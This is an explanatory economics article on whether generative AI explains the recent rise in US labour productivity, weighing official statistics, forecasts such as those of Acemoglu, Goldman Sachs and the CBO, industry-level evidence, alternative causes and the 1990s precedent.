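Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% between July and September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity*. The Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output grew at a rate of 3.7% and hours worked at only 0.1%. These rates assume the quarter's pace lasts a full year. Productivity actually rose about 0.9% over the three months.

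Over the year to that quarter, productivity rose by 2.1%. Quarterly rates vary much more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts the rate for the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%. It then fell to 1.8% in the fourth quarter, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), and to 0.8% in early 2026, according to Fleming's *Q1 2026* (2026), before rising to 2.1% in the spring. Changes in AI's usefulness don't explain swings this large over a few months.

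The figures are also revised after publication, and the 3.6% is still preliminary. The rate for the second quarter of 2026 was first reported as 1.4% and is now 2.1%. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters but left output unchanged, which raised productivity in each quarter. Together with a new quarter of data, this lifted average annual productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

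One quarter's figure is weak evidence about whether productivity has entered a period of faster growth, as a rough calculation shows. If productivity grows by an average of 2.7% a year in good periods and 1.5% in bad ones, the American averages for 2000–07 and 2007–19, and quarterly rates typically land about three points above or below the average, then someone who thought a good and a bad period equally likely should raise the probability of a good one to only about 55% after a 3.6% quarter. The 2.1% for the whole year is halfway between the two averages, so it shouldn't change the odds. In this crude model, it would take about nine years of good-period growth, on average, to make the odds of a good period 20 to 1.

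### Where the growth came from

Official figures split the growth in output per hour into capital deepening, changes in the workforce and total factor productivity (TFP). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives these growth rates for private businesses outside farming:

| Growth per year | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
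| Labour productivity | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| TFP | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Capital per hour worked | 2.9% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Hours worked | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% | −0.1% | 0.4% |

In 2025, capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points of the 2.2% rise in labour productivity, changes in the workforce 0.4 and TFP 0.8. (The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.)

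Capital deepening can't explain the whole pickup, though. Labour productivity grew 0.7 percentage points a year faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19, and 0.4 of those points came from growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which excludes the effect of extra equipment.

The timing doesn't fit well with AI as the source of growth in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth nearly halved between 2024 and 2025, as AI use was spreading faster. By the Census Bureau's old survey question, the share of firms using AI rose by four points between October 2024 and October 2025, after rising 2.3 points the year before. One year's TFP is noisy, and a J-curve would predict a dip while firms reorganise, but the best year for TFP so far came when few firms were using AI.

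These figures also show little sign of the data-centre boom. Capital input, which includes software and research as well as machines and buildings, grew by 2.7% in 2025, the same rate as in 2024. The 2025 estimate may change, because the preliminary method sorts capital into six broad types instead of the usual 90 or more, so servers and forklifts count as the same kind of equipment. The detailed method gives more weight to assets that lose value quickly, such as computers, so the final figures could attribute more of the growth to capital and less to TFP.

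### How forecasters get their numbers

Many forecasts of AI's effect on the economy rest on one multiplication:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If tasks that make up 10% of a country's costs become 20% cheaper, the country can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources. Multiplying the two percentages gives a good approximation for small changes. It leaves out new products, and it assumes that the people and machines no longer needed are put to equally useful work elsewhere.

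Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) to estimate the gain over ten years. About 20% of American work is exposed to AI, and Acemoglu assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of that within the decade, which gives 4.6% of the economy. Acemoglu put the average saving in labour costs at 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%. Then

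4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

That is less than 0.07% a year. Two of the inputs look dated. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, which is harder to install than a chatbot. The 27% is roughly the average result of two early experiments, one on writing with ChatGPT and the other the customer support study, which used GPT-3. Newer models can do more of the work, so both numbers should probably be higher now.

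In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years after wide adoption, or 16% in total. It assumed that AI could take over about a quarter of current work and that most people who lost their jobs would find other work. It also counted higher output from people who kept their jobs. The table shows the results of applying Acemoglu's formula to both sets of assumptions.

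| Share of the economy affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 4.6% | 30% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 25% (Goldman Sachs) | 14.4% | 3.6% | 0.35% |
| 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 64% | 16% | 1.5% |

Goldman's assumption that AI can do a larger share of work explains only part of the gap between the two forecasts. To reach 16%, AI would also have to cut the total cost of that work by nearly two thirds. That overstates the cut needed, because Goldman forecast labour productivity, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. Still, the forecasts disagree about how much AI saves as well as how much work it can do, and the experiments on speed provide evidence only about the savings.

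More recent forecasts fall between these two. BMO Economics' *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office, which advises American lawmakers, assumes generative AI will add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth and make output 1% higher by 2036. Most private-sector economists expect it to add 0.1 to 0.3 points a year to labour productivity growth. Anthropic's researchers estimated 1.8 points in November 2025, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 a few months later. Because Anthropic sells AI, the fact that it lowered its estimate is more informative than the estimate itself.

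If the Congressional Budget Office is right that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, the effect will be too small to detect in the national figures for a long time. The March 2026 revisions alone changed average growth by twice that much. An effect of 1.5 points would be much easier to detect, but it can't have arrived in full yet. Productivity grew by 2.1% in the latest year, only 0.6 points above the 2007–19 average, so a 1.5-point boost would mean that growth from all other sources had slowed sharply.

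### What AI could have added so far

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates the effect to date with a similar multiplication. The share of American work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. In a review of studies in real workplaces, AI raised productivity by 15% to 30% on average. Multiplying the extra 1.6% of hours by those gains gives about 0.25% to 0.5% more output.

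The Economist considers this estimate almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that people put every saved hour to good use. The first input may also be too high, since economists at the St. Louis Fed later estimated 5.2% of hours for early 2026. With that figure, the increase would be only 1.1 points and the gain 0.17% to 0.33%, spread over more than a year.

Executives' reports suggest an even smaller effect. Çakır Melek and Miller found that American productivity growth rose from 1.2% a year in the 2010s to 2.5% between late 2022 and mid-2025. The extra 1.3 points a year add up to 3.9% over three years. In the four-country survey, executives said AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over three years, and American executives put the gain at 0.24%. If they are right, AI accounts for roughly 6% or 7% of the extra growth. Even if every American firm that reported no effect had gained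 0.4% without noticing, AI would account for only about 15%.

The American finance chiefs' figure of a 1.8% gain in 2025 seems too high. If that held across the economy, everything else, including ordinary software, new machines and a better-educated workforce, would have added only 0.4%. BMO Economics notes that the study found larger perceived gains than measured ones and attributed the difference to a delay before the revenue arrives. Such a delay may explain the difference at some firms, but gains that haven't reached revenue can't explain why national output has already risen.

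### Which industries sped up

If AI caused the pickup, the industries that use AI most should have driven it. Çakır Melek and Miller tested this by combining the Chicago Fed's productivity data for each industry with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use.

Productivity grew faster in industries that use more AI, by about two percentage points a year for every ten percentage points of extra AI use. AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries, a moderate link. Cause and effect could run in either direction, because fast-growing industries have more money to spend on new tools.

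AI use accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution, for example, rose more than the information sector's, though manufacturers report using less AI.

The two results are compatible because an industry's contribution to national productivity growth depends on its size as well as its own productivity growth. An industry that produces 2% of national output and raises its productivity by 10% adds 0.2 points to national growth, while one that produces 12% and raises its productivity by 3% adds 0.36 points. Industries that use a lot of AI may be gaining from it and still be too small to account for most of the national growth.

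Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy (*Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector*, FRED Blog, St. Louis Fed, 2026). But the sector has averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, so only about six percentage points of the latest rise are unusual. If the sector produces a twentieth of national output, those six points add about 0.3 points to national growth, which is a meaningful amount from a sector with 1.8% of the jobs.

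It's less clear that this gain came from using AI, because the sector also sells AI and rents out the computers that run it. Çakır Melek and Miller found that growth within the sector had shifted towards data processing, hosting and publishing, as one would expect whether the gain came from using AI or from supplying it.

The pickup is also narrow. When Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contribution to growth, the bottom 64% of the economy had contributed nothing on balance. The largest contributors were retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate.

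Retail's gains are the hardest of these to attribute to AI. Only about 14% of retailers told the Census Bureau in May 2026 that they used it. Yet retail and farming led the growth in TFP in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). In 2025, labour productivity rose in 35 of 46 wholesale and retail industries, but in only 15 of 30 selected service industries. A few very large retailers could be using AI heavily without much raising the share of firms that use it, so the Census figure doesn't rule out AI as a cause of retail's gains, but crediting AI with them would require other evidence.

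### Other explanations for the pickup

Building data centres adds to output directly. Jason Furman of Harvard University estimates, according to The Economist, that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. This estimate measures spending and is weaker evidence about productivity than it seems. Without the data centres, some of the builders and electricians would have built something else. Imported chips also add nothing to American output, because statisticians subtract imports. The boom probably did support growth in 2025, but building data centres can't by itself raise a country's output per hour by 1.3 points a year for three years.

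Weak hiring is also often cited as a reason for the pickup in productivity. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that the labour force is growing slowly, so total hours are growing more slowly than in previous years while output keeps rising. That describes the pickup more than it explains it, since a firm that stops hiring normally produces less too. Average productivity rises only if the workers who weren't hired would have produced less than the average.

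The Economist argues that the loss of less productive jobs has raised average productivity. Tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, and temporary jobs have declined sharply. If 100 people each produce $100 an hour and another who produces $50 leaves, the average rises by about 0.5%. Hours grew by 0.4% in 2025, compared with 0.6% a year in 2007–19. If the missing 0.2% of hours would have been half as productive as the rest, their absence raised productivity by about 0.1%. For 2024, when hours fell slightly, the same calculation gives about 0.35%. Weak hiring and lower immigration may therefore explain some of the pickup, especially in 2024, but not most of it.

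Slow hiring can also hold productivity down. Nicole Cervi of the bank Wells Fargo told Marketplace that people often change jobs to find a better fit for their skills, but few are changing jobs now.

Immigration might also distort the statistics. Many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they send to the Bureau of Labor Statistics but leave them out of their reports to state unemployment insurance systems, which require names and Social Security numbers. The Bureau later uses those state reports to correct its headcounts, so, as Fleming points out, the correction can remove people who are still working. If it wrongly removed 0.5% of all hours, productivity would look about 0.5% higher than it was. Fleming thinks the problem may have grown in 2024 and 2025, when the Bureau revised hours down.

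Some causes of the rise in productivity go back to the pandemic. BMO Economics describes how workers left restaurants, hotels and some shops for better-paid jobs in technology, finance and business services. Labour shortages pushed firms to automate and to drop unnecessary meetings and paperwork. Applications to start a business have averaged about 450,000 a month since June 2020, nearly double the average for 2009 to 2019, and new firms often start with the latest technology. All of this began before ChatGPT was released. The move between industries should have faded by now, but new firms can take years to grow, so they are a plausible reason that productivity picked up in 2023 and 2024.

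There is no reliable estimate of how much each of these explanations contributes, and they overlap. For example, a new firm that buys AI tools and hires few people counts towards three of them.

### The case that the payoff has begun

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote both the J-curve paper and the customer support study, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the gains had started to show. Official statisticians had just cut their estimates of job growth, while output had stayed strong. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and took this as a sign that the economy had begun to leave the dip in the J-curve.

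Capital Economics, a research firm, had drawn a similar conclusion from the strong productivity figures of mid-2025. It argued that AI was bringing lasting benefits beyond the value of the data centres. One of its reasons was that productivity was growing faster in the United States than in other rich countries.

The same month, The Economist replied to this kind of argument with a lower estimate of productivity growth in 2025, about 1.9%. It added that output growth has exceeded employment growth by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so the gap in 2025 was not unusual. The official figure, published in March, was 2.2%, slightly closer to The Economist's estimate than to Brynjolfsson's. It was also lower than the 3.0% for 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 2025 was the turning point.

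The international comparison has weakened too. British output per hour rose by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, more than in America, according to *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026). That figure comes from the first release to use a new method, and part of the rise came from a 0.5% fall in hours. Britain has also done much worse than America over a longer period, gaining 8.8% in total since 2019, or a little over 1% a year. Britain's one good year makes the latest American figure look less exceptional, but it doesn't disprove the American case.

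Optimists can still argue that the gains are real and have gone mostly to employers. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year, less than half as fast as productivity. Firms as a whole are therefore keeping a larger share of what they produce. AI replacing labour could explain this, but so could workers being too worried about finding another job to ask for a raise.

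### How well the 1990s fit

Most discussions of AI and productivity refer to the 1990s, when productivity growth picked up years after offices began using computers. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) makes the comparison with a statistical model. The model assumes that the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth, and uses about 70 years of data to estimate which type of period it is in now.

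With data up to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% probability of a high-growth period when it uses labour productivity and 21% when it uses TFP. Averaging the two would be a mistake because only TFP excludes capital deepening. This version of TFP also tries to remove the effect of firms working their staff and machines harder, as when a factory adds a night shift and produces more with the same machines without becoming more efficient.

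The 21% probability is more relevant to AI, since lasting gains should eventually appear in TFP. It is low but far from zero. Three more quarters of labour productivity data have come out since, showing growth of 0.8%, 2.1% and 3.6%. Their average of about 2.2% is too close to the middle to change the first probability much.

The model was also run with data ending in 1997 to see what it would have shown during the last boom. Both probabilities were rising, and labour productivity again gave the more optimistic signal, but neither was conclusive even though the boom had already started. Uncertainty at the time was greater, because the test used revised data that nobody had then. Daly (2026), president of the San Francisco Fed, writes in *The AI Moment?* that the figures available in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration, and that later revisions put its start before 1995. Daly also describes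 how Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the official numbers and looked at what individual businesses were doing with computers.

This is a good reason not to treat today's figures as proof that AI has failed, but a poor reason to expect a boom. Labour productivity can grow faster than total factor productivity whenever firms invest heavily, whether or not the investment turns out well. The comparison also uses only one case, which people remember because it ended in a boom. A fair test would count how often the same pattern appeared and no boom followed.

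The economy also differs from that of the 1990s, when capital input grew by 4.7% a year, compared with 2.7% in 2025. Hours worked grew by 1.7% a year in the 1990s, so firms were hiring quickly while raising output per hour. Today hours are barely growing. Daly also points to other causes of the 1990s boom that AI can't reproduce, including deregulation, global trade and stable food and energy prices.

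Greenspan's method of looking at changes in how businesses operate might be the most useful one to borrow. In the 1990s, retailers were using computers to hold less stock and trucking companies were using GPS to avoid driving empty, and both changes were visible in the businesses before they appeared in national data. Daly looked for similar changes in 2026 and found lenders that had automated steps in a loan application without changing the process itself. Much of the 1990s productivity revival came from shops and warehouses that bought computers rather than from computer makers. Fleming reports that by 2025, half of the technology firms in the S&P 500 had deeply integrated AI into their business, but fewer than 6% of the other firms had.
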